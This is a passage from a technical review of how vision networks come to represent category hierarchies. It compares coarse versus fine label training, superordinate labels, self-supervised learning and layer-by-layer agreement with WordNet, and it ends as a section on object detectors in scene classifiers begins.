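Networks trained on as few as eight classes were at least as similar to the higher visual areas of both species as those trained on 1,000 classes, and their advantage on human judgments was larger. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes agreed with people better than every ready-made network in the comparison, including DINOv3 and CLIP, although Mehta and Bonner didn't test those differences for statistical significance. The labels made little difference in early visual areas, and a network with random weights was the closest match to the macaques' primary visual cortex.

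The eight-class network's advantage in matching human judgments extended across many kinds of object. When Mehta and Bonner compared each concept's distances to all the others, this network matched human judgments more closely for 82% of the concepts. Its average agreement was also higher in all ten broad groups of concepts, with the largest advantage for living things and the smallest for the body and clothing.

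### Which coarse labels work

Training on few classes doesn't by itself make a network more similar to the higher visual areas. When Mehta and Bonner split the photographs into classes along the main directions of variation in the raw pixels, which reflect features such as brightness and contrast, the trained networks resembled those areas less than a random-weight network did.

Eight classes chosen by hand worked. They were the combinations of three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model assigned each ImageNet class to one of the eight, and the researchers corrected its answers. Labels from WordNet also worked, but only with more classes.

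| Source of coarse labels | Human visual cortex, compared with 1,000-class training | Human judgments, compared with 1,000-class training |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 2 to 64 classes | Matches or exceeds it from 8 classes | Exceeds it from 2 classes |
| DINOv3, 2 to 64 classes | Reaches the same level | Exceeds it from 8 classes |
| Handcrafted, 8 classes | Matches it | Exceeds it |
| WordNet, 2 to 57 classes | Exceeds it at 57 classes | Exceeds it from 10 classes |

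WordNet labels may perform poorly with very few classes because almost every photograph gets the same label. Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021), in *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, count just three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes under "abstract entity" (bubble, street sign and traffic light), while nearly all the others are physical entities. If WordNet's two-class labels follow that division, they carry about 0.03 bits of information per photograph, compared with 1 bit for a median split, so the network would have almost nothing to learn.

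The main result also held for ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. This evidence is somewhat weaker because Mehta and Bonner trained only one network of each design per label set and evaluated the transformer after 20 epochs of a 90-epoch training schedule.

In another test, they trained networks on only ten photographs from each ImageNet category, about 1% of the training set. With coarse labels from CLIP, these networks still agreed better with human judgments than a 1,000-class network trained on all the photographs did. But the labels required much more data, because Mehta and Bonner had calculated the directions and medians from all 1.26 million photographs.

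Training on coarse labels arranged the categories differently, rather than just removing detail from what a 1,000-class network learns. Mehta and Bonner tested this by reducing both kinds of network to their strongest directions of variation and comparing them again with the brain scans and human judgments. If coarse training only removed detail, the scores should have converged when few directions remained. But with three or more directions, the coarsely trained network was consistently closer to both the scans and the judgments.

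### What agreement with people leaves out

A network can agree well with human similarity judgments and still be poor at telling subclasses apart. Of the 1,854 concepts, 205 are living things, so only 11% of the distances from "gorilla" to other concepts are to other living things. A network can improve its score for "gorilla" just by moving gorillas farther from engines and asparagus, without arranging the animals any better. The gain for living things therefore doesn't show that the network distinguishes gorillas from other apes.

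Mehta and Bonner also averaged the representations of each concept's photographs (a mean of about 14 per concept) before measuring distances. This averaging can hide overlap between concepts. The researchers accept that recognising many fine categories requires learning more than a handful of broad distinctions.

A further analysis of the brain scans helps to explain the result. It used a linear model, which could reweight each network's features, to predict the activity at each point in the brain instead of comparing distances. On this measure, networks trained on eight coarse classes came close to the 1,000-class network, and those trained on 32 matched it. The 1,000-class network may therefore contain much of the same information about broad categories, but with less influence on the distances between images. Probes and clustering can disagree for the same reason.

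It is also unclear how much the labels depend on what the network that produced them had already learned. An eight-class label contains at most three bits, but CLIP's whole training determined where the class boundaries went. Labels from AlexNet have the same problem, since AlexNet had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the handcrafted labels rely on what people know about objects. The best evidence against this objection is that labels derived from DINOv3, which learned without labels or captions, also worked. Even so, the experiment shows only that a few labels are enough once a person or network has identified which divisions matter.

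### Basic-level and superordinate labels

Psychologists call "dog" a basic-level category because people usually find that level easiest for identifying objects. "Mammal" is superordinate and "beagle" is subordinate. ImageNet's labels are mostly subordinate, so earlier researchers wondered whether labels closer to everyday speech would lead a network to arrange categories more as people do.

Peterson and colleagues compared an InceptionV3 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with one trained on 308 basic-level labels for the same photographs. They built a tree from each network's penultimate representations. The basic-level network's tree split into dogs, artificial things and natural things, although the labels did not include "artificial" or "natural". Dogs probably got their own branch because they make up more than 10% of ImageNet. The 1,000-class network's tree had no clear structure.

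They also had people rate the similarity of 120 images in pairs. The basic-level network explained 57% of the variation in the ratings, and the 1,000-class network explained 38%. This gap isn't conclusive, because they trained the basic-level network themselves but downloaded the 1,000-class network already trained. They also note that in earlier work, a comparable network trained only on subordinate labels did about as well as their basic-level network.

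Their fine-tuning experiment is more convincing because it starts from one network and changes it. Peterson and colleagues froze all of the 1,000-class network except its last block and continued training with basic-level labels added. The share of variation it explained rose from 38% to 57%. When they added the subordinate labels to the basic-level network instead, its share fell from 57% to 41%. Retraining a small part of the network was therefore enough to substantially change how categories were arranged at the penultimate layer, in either direction.

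Peterson and colleagues then tried an experiment from research on how people learn words. People who see one Dalmatian called a "dax" tend to assume that other dogs are daxes too, but they become more cautious after seeing three Dalmatians. To imitate this, the researchers made the probability of extending a word to a new image proportional to

exp(−n · d)

where n is the number of examples and d is the distance from the new image to their average representation. The network trained only on subordinate labels hardly extended the word from Dalmatians to other dogs. The networks with basic-level labels did so more readily, as one would expect if all the breeds were closer together. The growing caution comes from n in the formula, so the networks didn't have to learn that part.

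Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, directly measured whether a network trained on coarse categories can tell the finer ones apart. They trained one small convolutional network on 30 basic-level categories and another of the same design on the ten superordinate categories that contain them, such as mammal, fruit and vehicle. They tested both networks on photographs from a different collection.

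| Accuracy on the 30 basic-level categories | Trained on 10 superordinate labels | Trained on 30 basic-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 80% | 87% |
| Nearest category average | 66% | 80% |

The superordinate network assigned the correct one of its ten labels 95% of the time. If its features contained only that label information, guessing among the three categories under each label would give about 32% accuracy. The probe's 80% is far higher, although a probe on a random-weight network would probably achieve some of that accuracy too. Superordinate training lowered accuracy by only 7 points with the probe, but by 14 points when Ahn and colleagues assigned each image to the category with the most similar average. The probe could therefore still mostly distinguish the finer categories, but their images were less neatly grouped.

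The 30 categories are also quite easy to tell apart. Lions, gazelles and orangutans share the label "mammal" here, and they look much less alike than two breeds of dog.

Ahn and colleagues' results on similarity to people partly agree with Mehta and Bonner's. In an odd-one-out test with three objects from different superordinate categories, the superordinate network predicted people's choices 63% of the time, compared with 59% for the basic-level network. When all three objects came from the same category, such as a lemon, an orange and a banana, the superordinate network scored 59% and the basic-level network 56%. This second comparison does test the arrangement within a superclass, but it used only ten sets of objects and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

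The brain scans seem to show the opposite. The superordinate network had the lowest average correlation with brain activity of the four label-trained networks, at 0.42, compared with 0.50 for the basic-level network. A network trained first on superordinate and then on basic-level labels had the highest, at 0.54, and it was the only one significantly better than the superordinate network. This is weak evidence against Mehta and Bonner, because it comes from three people and two photographs per category. Ahn and colleagues' 30 "fine" labels would also be coarse in Mehta and Bonner's experiment, which counts anything up to 64 classes as coarse.

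Ahn and colleagues also tried superordinate categories that made no sense, such as one combining flutes, lemons and lions. They trained a network on these labels and then on the 30 basic-level ones. It recognised distorted images and matched brain activity well, at times about as well as the network that started with sensible superordinate labels. This result is compatible with the failure of Mehta and Bonner's pixel-based labels, because the two kinds of label require different things from a network. A network can learn many pixel-based labels from brightness and colour alone, but it still has to recognise flutes, lemons and lions individually to give them the same label. Nguyen and Kornblith's shuffled superclasses also led networks to separate the unrelated objects under each label.

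Broader labels seem to make the network's own hierarchy less detailed. Huang and colleagues trained AlexNet on 866 ImageNet categories, once with two labels (living things and artifacts) and once with 19 labels such as bird, reptile and furnishing. They report that the two-label version formed the coarsest hierarchy, and that a version trained on all 1,000 classes formed the most detailed. This is compatible with the gains on human judgments, because most pairs of objects in a large, varied collection belong to different broad categories.

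### The case for fine labels

Fine labels look much better when networks are tested on recognising things than on matching human judgments. In pretraining, a network learns one task and then reuses what it learned for another. Huh, Agrawal and Efros found in 2016 that a network could pretrain on far fewer ImageNet classes without losing much on later tasks such as locating objects in pictures. We can't tell from this result how such a network would do if the later task required fine distinctions.

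Hong and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer and the full ImageNet collection of 12.7 million photographs. They replaced its 21,843 labels with broader and broader WordNet categories, down to 38, and pretrained a new network on each set. They then measured accuracy on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, once with a linear probe and once after further training of the whole network:

| Labels in pretraining | Linear probe | Whole network trained further |
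|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| 5,995 | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| 2,281 | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| 519 | 69.0% | 77.5% |
| 160 | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| 38 | 57.4% | 72.8% |

Probe accuracy fell with each step towards broader labels, by 24 points in total. With 38 labels, it was still 57%, whereas knowing the correct label and guessing the class within it would give at most 3.8% accuracy on the 1,000 classes. The network therefore represented many differences between classes it had learned to label alike. Without a random-weight baseline, it is unclear how many of these differences came from training. Further training of the whole network narrowed the gap between 38 and 21,843 labels from 24 points to 10, since the network could then relearn some of the missing distinctions.

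Fine labels also helped with the very broad question of whether the object in a picture is a living thing. When the network was pretrained on that question alone and then trained on it again, it misclassified 7.9% of photographs. The error rate was 6.6% when the network was pretrained on the 21,843 labels before being trained on the question.

Pretraining on fine labels improved accuracy only when Hong and colleagues retrained the whole network. When they kept the weights fixed and trained only a linear probe, the network pretrained on fine labels distinguished living things from everything else with 87.5% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for the network pretrained on that distinction. Fine labels had apparently produced features useful for the broad distinction without making it especially easy to extract with a linear probe. This fits Mehta and Bonner's finding that coarse labels make broad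 categories more prominent.

Pretraining on more labels doesn't always reduce error. Hong and colleagues pretrained networks on iNaturalist 2021 using labels from different levels of the biological classification, then trained them further to recognise 11 broad groups. With ResNet-34, the error was 5.25% after pretraining on the 11 groups, 4.79% with 1,103 labels and 4.84% with 6,485. They call this curve U-shaped, but the rise at the end is very small.

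The choice of fine labels made a bigger difference. Random labels gave errors of 6.1% to 6.6%, worse than no subdivision. Labels made by clustering CLIP's representations within each of the 11 groups gave errors from 5.14% with 22 labels to 5.37% with 22,528, and the best result was only slightly better than the baseline. Clustering the whole collection without regard to the 11 groups always gave errors above the baseline. CLIP-derived labels that make a network's distances more humanlike therefore don't necessarily help it classify animals and plants.

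Pirovano and colleagues studied when training on fine labels improves coarse classification. They trained pairs of small networks on the same images, one with two coarse labels and one with their subclasses. To compare the two, they summed the second network's subclass probabilities under each coarse label. On four image datasets, fine labels helped when the training images were few relative to the number of weights in the network. With more images, training on the coarse labels was better.

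How the subclasses were grouped in the coarse task mattered just as much. When the researchers grouped cats with dogs and cars with trucks, fine labels never helped, because the coarse task didn't require distinguishing cats from dogs. When they grouped cats with trucks and dogs with cars, fine labels helped consistently, because the coarse task did require that distinction. They call the share of boundaries that only the fine task needs "boundary redundancy", but they found no way to measure it for photographs in general.

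To control redundancy exactly, they made artificial data from points on concentric circles, with the coarse label alternating from one circle to the next. If every circle is its own subclass, the fine and coarse tasks require the same boundaries and the redundancy is zero. If 30% of the points on each circle belong to a different subclass from the rest, the redundancy is 0.3, and a network trained on fine labels has to draw extra boundaries that don't help with the coarse task. At zero redundancy, fine labels never did worse than coarse ones. As redundancy rose, their advantage shrank, and on large datasets fine labels helped only when redundancy was low.

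The two-part loss described earlier explains why the amount of data matters. With few images, many different networks fit the coarse labels. The intra-class loss favours those that also separate the subclasses, and these networks often generalise better. With many images, fewer networks fit the coarse labels, so a small network may have to lose some coarse accuracy to separate the subclasses. Consistent with this, Pirovano and colleagues found that as the dataset grew, networks trained on fine labels became less accurate even on their training images.

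Pirovano and colleagues' results may be compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, who found a benefit from fine labels for coherent groups of animals and plants. Hong and colleagues used much larger networks, which have the capacity to learn extra boundaries, and their theorem predicts a benefit mainly on unusual images. But Pirovano and colleagues' rule doesn't extend to all large networks. When they tried AlexNet, which has very many weights for the amount of data, the trend reversed, and they haven't explained why.

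### Training with no labels

A network can also learn from photographs without labels, but in 2014 this seemed to produce the wrong kind of structure. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared many models with inferior temporal cortex, a brain region important for recognising objects. Most of the models were untrained or had learned without labels, and none of them reproduced the region's division into categories. A deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled images came closer. Its correlation with the human data was 0.24, compared with 0.17 for the best of the others.

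Self-supervised learning has improved greatly since then. Like the label-free part of Grafit, a typical method trains a network to give two altered versions of a photograph similar representations. The network could do this perfectly by giving every photograph the same representation, so the loss needs another part to prevent that. Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, studied a method called VICReg, whose loss is

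λ · s(Z, Z′) + μ · [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + ν · [c(Z) + c(Z′)]

Here Z and Z′ are the representations of the two versions of a batch of photographs, and s is the average squared distance between matching pairs. The term v penalises activations that vary too little across photographs, and c penalises activations that vary together. The coefficients λ, μ and ν weight the three terms.

One study trained networks on CIFAR-100 without labels and used the dataset's 100 classes and 20 superclasses only to examine the result. To measure clustering, it assigned each training image to the class with the nearest average representation. This assignment was almost always correct when each photograph counted as its own class, made up of altered versions of that photograph. For the 100 real classes, it was correct 41% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

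Versions of the same photograph came together early in training and that grouping hardly changed afterwards, but photographs of the same kind of object kept moving closer together until the end. During this later stage, the part of the loss that matches pairs improved little, while the part that keeps representations varied continued to fall. Ben-Shaul and colleagues therefore attribute most of the grouping by meaning to the second part, although they can't yet explain how it does this.

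A representation that could fit any set of labels wouldn't tell us much about meaning. To rule this out, one experiment used a separate classifier's predictions at different stages of its training as labels for linear probes. The classifier's early predictions were close to arbitrary, and its late ones nearly matched the true classes. As self-supervised training went on, probes on the self-supervised model became much better at predicting the meaningful labels but hardly improved on the arbitrary ones.

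The networks also learned some hierarchy. Probes for both the classes and the superclasses improved during training, and the superclass probes gained relatively more in the deeper layers. The best layer for the 100 classes came before the last one. Even when networks are trained without labels, the final layers seem to favour broader categories, so fine distinctions may be easier to detect a little earlier in the network.

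It's harder to say whether labels still have an advantage. In Ben-Shaul and colleagues' experiment, the self-supervised network grouped new photographs by class slightly better than a network trained with labels. But the label-trained network had learned without altered images, and adding them improved its grouping considerably. Ahn and colleagues found that a large, ready-made self-supervised network generally recognised distorted images better than their small label-trained ones. When they used the self-supervised method with a matching network and the same photographs, it did far worse.

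Mehta and Bonner's labels from DINOv3 offer newer, indirect evidence that the main directions in DINOv3 follow distinctions that matter to people, even though nobody gave it the names of any objects. Eight classes based on DINOv3's representations were enough to train a network whose distances matched human judgments better than those of a 1,000-class network. If those representations had varied mainly with colour and brightness, the labels should have failed as the pixel-based ones did.

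## Where and when the hierarchy appears in standard classifiers

Networks trained on the standard ImageNet labels with cross-entropy loss come to represent a beagle as more like a poodle than like a truck, even though neither the labels nor the loss encodes this similarity. The labels are a flat list, and the loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. If a network gives "beagle" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 goes to "poodle" or to "truck".

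### Agreement with WordNet

Huang and colleagues averaged a pretrained AlexNet's class scores over photographs of each of the 1,000 classes, then correlated the averages for every pair of classes. Toy poodle and miniature poodle had the highest correlation, 0.99, and snail and fur coat had the lowest, −0.62. The classes formed two large clusters, living things and artifacts, with smaller clusters inside them.

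The researchers compared these correlations with a standard measure of similarity in WordNet,

similarity = 2N / (N₁ + N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the depths of the two classes in the tree and N is the depth of their nearest shared ancestor. Golden retriever is at level 18 and garbage truck at level 12, and their nearest shared ancestor is "whole", at level 4, so their similarity is 8/30, or 0.27. Golden and Labrador retrievers share an ancestor at level 17, so theirs is 34/36, or 0.94.

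AlexNet's similarities between classes correlated with WordNet's at 0.56 over all classes, 0.70 among living things and 0.41 among artifacts. The correlations within the two groups are better evidence of a detailed hierarchy, because the split between living things and artifacts can't raise them. Five other networks, from the VGG and ResNet families, arranged the classes much as AlexNet did, with correlations above 0.89.

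Related objects often appear in the same photographs, which could have produced the hierarchy. To test this, Huang and colleagues kept one object in each photograph, painted everything outside its bounding box white and trained a new AlexNet on the edited images. Its similarities still correlated at 0.83 with the original network's. The rectangular boxes include a little background, but the hierarchy clearly doesn't depend on whole scenes.

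### Agreement with word vectors

People built WordNet by hand. In *Words as a window*, Dharmaretnam, Foster and Fyshe (2021) instead used word vectors, lists of numbers that a program computes from how words occur together in text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors.

As in representational similarity analysis, the researchers compared patterns of similarity. For beagle and truck, say, they list how strongly the representation of a photograph of each correlates with those of all the other classes. They make the same two lists from the word vectors. The pair passes the test if

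corr(beagle image, beagle word) + corr(truck image, truck word)

is greater than the sum with the two words swapped. Guessing would pass 50% of pairs. In ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 the pass rate rose through the layers, though with dips inside the networks' building blocks, and it followed a similar course for all six sets of word vectors.

The test is quite easy to pass. By Huang and colleagues' count, ImageNet has 517 classes of artifacts and 407 of living things, so about 42% of all pairs contain one artifact and one living thing. A network that could separate only those two groups would pass the test on these pairs and on half of the rest, or about 71% in total. The pass rate can therefore rise without any improvement in the finer levels of the hierarchy.

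Dharmaretnam and colleagues also trained a network called FractalNet on CIFAR-100 with randomly shuffled labels. It learned the shuffled labels for 99.9% of the training photographs, but its pass rate stayed low throughout. The photographs and the architecture are therefore not enough to produce the match with language, and the labels also have to correspond to something the pictures have in common.

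### Resemblance or meaning

Things that are close in WordNet usually look alike, so agreement with WordNet doesn't show that a network has learned anything beyond appearance. In *Not just a matter of semantics*, Brust and Denzler (2018) measured how well visual similarity agrees with WordNet similarity on CIFAR-100. They combined five measures of visual similarity, such as pixel differences, and found a rank correlation of only 0.23 with WordNet. Much of that came from each class being most similar to itself, which alone gave a correlation of 0.17.

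One of the five measures was how often trained ResNet-32 networks confused two classes. By itself, it correlated with WordNet at 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the trivial baseline. The networks' errors followed WordNet more closely than the combined visual measure did, so the networks weren't just reproducing pixel similarity. They could still have relied on more abstract similarities, such as shared fur or wheels, which the other four measures would mostly miss.

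Cases where appearance and meaning diverge are more informative. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) reports that a network placed football helmets close to soccer balls, although the two are far apart in WordNet. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, found similar links in newer networks. One network treated coral reefs as similar to boletes, mushrooms that grow in coral-like clumps, and another linked toucans to green mambas, probably because both have green markings. Coral reefs were also close to the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them. That link probably comes from shared scenery, so the hierarchy does reflect some co-occurrence.

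Filus and colleagues looked for such links in the final layer's weights, which requires no photographs. They compared the weights for 100 classes, linked the most similar ones in a tree and averaged the WordNet depth of each linked pair's nearest shared ancestor. The average was about 7 to 8 levels for most of the eight networks, and 8.4 to 9.1 when they built the tree from WordNet's own similarities. They describe the networks' hierarchies as highly specific, but an average of 7 or 8 would be compatible with many rather general links among animals, because "animal" is at level 7 in the branch containing dogs and "dog" is at level 14. DINOv2, which learned without labels, scored about the same as the classifiers when the researchers compared its average features for each class.

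Studies that compare networks with people also find that networks rely heavily on appearance. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) broke both a classifier's representations and human similarity judgments into dimensions. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, while the network's were mainly visual.

People sometimes go by looks rather than meaning, even where networks do not. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) studied objects made to resemble animals. People perceive these objects as animal-like, but networks showed this bias only after training explicitly on such objects.

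*Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* (Boger and Firestone, 2026) describes a better-controlled comparison using "visual anagrams", generated pictures that can look like an animal or an object while nearly all their simpler features, such as texture, stay the same. The study tested people, but researchers could give the same pictures to a classifier. If its representation moved from the animals to the artifacts when the interpretation changed, texture and colour couldn't be the reason, though overall shape still could.

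Visible features that related things share, such as fur and legs, can explain most of these results. There is little evidence so far that standard classifiers group things by meaning when the things don't share such features.

### Finding density peaks

A hierarchy in the class scores must have formed in earlier layers. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues traced it through ResNet152 using 90,000 training photographs from 300 ImageNet classes. In each layer, they looked for peaks in density, where images were packed more closely than in the surrounding region.

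They first estimate the density around each image from the distances to its k nearest neighbours. An image is a peak if it has a higher density than all of those neighbours and isn't among the k nearest neighbours of a denser image. Every other image joins the group of its nearest neighbour of higher density, and following these links from image to image leads to a peak.

Some of these peaks are just accidents of sampling. To remove them, the researchers find the saddle between two groups, which is the densest point on their border, like the pass between two hills. They merge a peak into its neighbour if

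log ρ_peak − log ρ_saddle < 2Z √((4k + 2) / (k(k + 1)))

where ρ is density and Z sets how cautious the test is. With k = 30 and Z = 1, for example, the right-hand side is 0.72, so a peak survives only if it is about twice as dense as the saddle. The method uses no labels and doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.

| Layer of ResNet152 | Density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two large ones, roughly light and dark pictures |
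| 34 | One |
| 97 | Two large ones, mostly animals and mostly artifacts |
| 142 | The same two, with 97% of the images |
| 148 | Many, including insects, birds, ships and buildings |
| 153 (output) | Individual classes, with related ones joined by high saddles |

The early layers therefore remove a grouping that is irrelevant to the task before the later layers build a useful one. At layer 34, the most common nearest neighbours were very simple pictures, such as blobs on a plain background. One such picture was among the nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images.

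The individual classes then emerge abruptly. At layer 142, only 10% of an average image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, but by layer 152 around 70% did. The ARI between peaks and classes rose from 0 to 0.55 over the same layers. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, in which a liquid suddenly starts to form crystals. They used the heights of the saddles in the output layer to build a tree of the animals, which separated mammals from other animals and placed similar dog breeds together.

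Ten other networks, including VGG and DenseNet models, showed the same late jump in neighbours from the same class. The jump looks sudden partly because of how it was measured. Counting nearest neighbours detects no change until images of a class are closer to one another than to almost all other images, whereas linear probes on the same kind of network improve gradually. ResNet152's design may also contribute, since layer 142 begins its last stage, which has coarser feature maps and more features. The photographs came from the training set, so the classes might be less distinct in new photographs.

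Correlations with WordNet rise earlier and more smoothly. In AlexNet they were 0.21 and 0.15 in the first two layers, 0.41 in the third, and 0.51 and 0.53 in the next two. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, compared two ways of calculating them for ResNet-50:

| Correlation with WordNet | Distances between individual images | Distances between class averages |
|---|---|---|
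| First block | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Second block | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Third block | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Class scores | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The hierarchy seems complete by the third block when measured with class averages, but it keeps developing in individual images, because averaging removes much of the variation that still mixes the classes together. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports something similar in DINOv2, where information about the ImageNet hierarchy increases from layer to layer in the part of the representation that summarises the whole image.

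### Broad categories come first in training

Malashin and colleagues also tracked the hierarchy while training a ResNet-50 on the 1,000 flat labels for 200 epochs (passes through the data). To measure accuracy on broad categories, they sorted the classes into 398 animals, 522 artifacts and 80 others, and checked whether the predicted class was in the correct group. Mistaking a beagle for a poodle, for example, counted as correct. The network reached 95% of its final accuracy on these groups within 6 epochs.

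But any three groups are easier to get right than 1,000 classes, because a wrong guess often lands in the right group by luck. For comparison, the researchers therefore divided the classes at random into three groups of the same sizes. If the network identifies the class correctly with probability a, its expected accuracy on the random groups is

a + (1 − a)(0.522² + 0.398² + 0.080²) = a + 0.437(1 − a)

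The final class accuracy was 79%, which gives 88%, close to the measured 87.6%. To reach 95% of that, the network needs a class accuracy of about 70%, which took 64 epochs. Luck helps equally with both kinds of group, so the difference between 6 and 64 epochs must come from which classes the network confuses. Early in training, it mostly confuses animals with other animals and artifacts with other artifacts.

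The same order appears at finer levels. Malashin and colleagues repeated the comparison using only animals:

| Number of animal groups | Epochs needed, WordNet groups | Epochs needed, random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 |

They call this tendency hypernym bias (a hypernym is a broader term, as "dog" is for "beagle"). They also found it in ResNet-18, MobileNet-V3 and a vision transformer. The bias was weaker on CIFAR-100, whose superclasses contain only five classes each.

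After 6 epochs, the network's accuracy on the broad groups was 92.8%, which is 95% of its final accuracy of 97.7%. It was still making about three times as many errors between groups as it would at the end of training.

Huang and colleagues saw the hierarchy form even faster when they trained AlexNet from scratch. After one epoch, the network identified 8.9% of photographs correctly, compared with 51% at the end of training, but its class similarities already correlated with WordNet's at 0.60. The arrangement of 19 broad categories, such as bird and device, had stopped improving by then, while the arrangement of classes within them took about 40 epochs to settle, at an average correlation of 0.38.

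Malashin and colleagues favour the same frequency argument as Hong and colleagues, that training strengthens widely shared features sooner. They also tested another possible explanation, that networks learn blurry, large-scale patterns first and that these are enough to tell animals from artifacts. If so, blurring the photographs should do less harm to a network early in training than late, but they found no such difference.

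### The dispute over early layers

*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) argues that early layers learn the broad categories and late layers the narrow ones. After one epoch of training, AlexNet's errors already fell mostly within large groups such as natural objects. The neurons in early layers had nearly stopped changing by the second epoch, while those in deeper layers kept changing for much longer. Alsallakh and colleagues inferred from this timing that the early layers' features separate the broad groups.

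They trained a linear classifier on each layer's features to predict individual classes, then calculated its recall for each group, meaning the share of the group's photographs that it assigns to any class in the group. They report that early layers separate broad groups almost as well as the output layer does.

Malashin and colleagues ran nearly the same test on newer networks and disagreed. They trained probes on the 1,000 classes and measured accuracy on the three broad groups. For a ResNet-18, the results were:

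| Source of features | Accuracy on three broad groups |
|---|---|
| First block | 73.2% |
| Second block | 79.6% |
| Third block | 87.7% |
| Fourth block | 95.5% |
| Class scores | 95.8% |

Always answering "artifact" would give 52% accuracy, so the first block contains useful information about the broad groups. But a probe on the first block makes about six times as many errors as a probe on the class scores. The later layers were also better in ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, for both broad and narrow categories.

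Both findings can hold if the claim is only that early layers separate broad groups fairly well. The stronger claim, that they do so nearly as well as the output, is false for the ResNets. It could still be true of AlexNet, which has just eight layers and a less accurate output. Malashin and colleagues' probes probably understate somewhat how well the early layers separate the groups, because they were trained on only ten photographs per class. Probes trained on the full training set did significantly better on ResNet-18, though the later layers remained ahead. A classifier that called everything an animal would have perfect recall for animals, so high recall shows separation only if it holds for all the groups at once. A random-weight baseline would help here too.

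The argument from timing is not conclusive. Dharmaretnam and colleagues also found that FractalNet's first layers settled within a few epochs, so that part of Alsallakh and colleagues' account seems right. But the broad categories could appear early in training because the later layers learn them before the finer ones, using early features that are already good enough. The density peaks fit this explanation better, since animals and artifacts don't form separate peaks in ResNet152 until around layer 97.

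Alsallakh and colleagues also added outputs to AlexNet's early layers and trained them to predict broad groups. The share of photographs whose correct label wasn't among the network's five best guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.0%. This shows what early layers can do when they are trained directly on broad labels, which standard training doesn't give them.

### Whether late training erases the hierarchy

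Full neural collapse would leave no hierarchy among the class averages, and two studies found signs of a shift in that direction during training. In Malashin and colleagues' ResNet-50, the correlation with WordNet rose quickly during the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the top layers midway through training and then declined. Filus and colleagues' depth measure also grew rapidly and later fell.

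To study the end point, Malashin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 using Papyan and colleagues' recipe for collapse. On a UMAP map of individual photographs, related classes no longer seemed close together, as if the hierarchy had disappeared. But on a map of the class averages, the hierarchy gradually weakened while remaining visible until the last epoch.

The researchers suggest that averaging removes noise. UMAP's reliance on nearest neighbours may be another reason. Once each class is tight enough, all of an image's nearest neighbours belong to its own class, so the map contains almost no information about which classes are close to each other. A map of class averages has one point per class, so every neighbour represents a different class. The same problem could explain some of the decline in ResNet-50, because the researchers ran UMAP on the representations before measuring distances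 there too.

A correlation also doesn't measure how pronounced the hierarchy is. Suppose the average representations of dogs and cats are 0.9 apart, and both are 1.1 from trucks. If further training changes these distances to 0.99 and 1.01, the correlation with the tree stays perfect, but the difference between the distances shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02. Researchers need to report this difference as well as the correlation to tell whether a hierarchy is fading.

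Most of the evidence suggests that ordinary training weakens the hierarchy without erasing it. The hierarchy in fully trained networks still agrees with WordNet, and ResNet152's output layer groups similar dog breeds together. Malashin and colleagues observed no collapse when they used data augmentation, as most practitioners do.

A weak hierarchy could also explain why some researchers barely see one. Peterson and colleagues found no clear structure in the tree they built from a 1,000-class network, and four broad classes overlapped when Mehta and Bonner plotted a standard AlexNet's two strongest directions of variation. A correlation over hundreds of thousands of pairs of classes can detect small, consistent differences in distance that are hard to see in a diagram.

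## Units and directions that respond to unlabelled objects

A photograph labelled "bedroom" nearly always contains a bed and often a lamp, though neither is labelled. Most research on such objects has looked for single units that respond to them. In a convolutional network, a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so its output is a map of activations. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 units, each with a map of 13 by 13 positions. If a unit responds to lamps, its map also shows roughly where the lamp is.

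People who say that a network "detects lamps" may mean that one of its units responds selectively to lamps, that a linear probe can decode from a layer whether a lamp is present, or that the network uses that information to choose a label. These claims need different evidence. Suppose one unit has an activation of 1 for lamps and balloons, and another has an activation of 1 for lamps and vases. Neither unit is selective for lamps, but their sum is 2 for a lamp and 1 for a balloon or a vase, so a probe can pick out the lamps. But the network doesn't use either unit to choose a label if the later layers give both a weight of zero.

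### Beds and lamps in a scene classifier

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) compares two networks that share AlexNet's design. One learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the other learned 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom and art gallery, from 2.4 million photographs without object labels.

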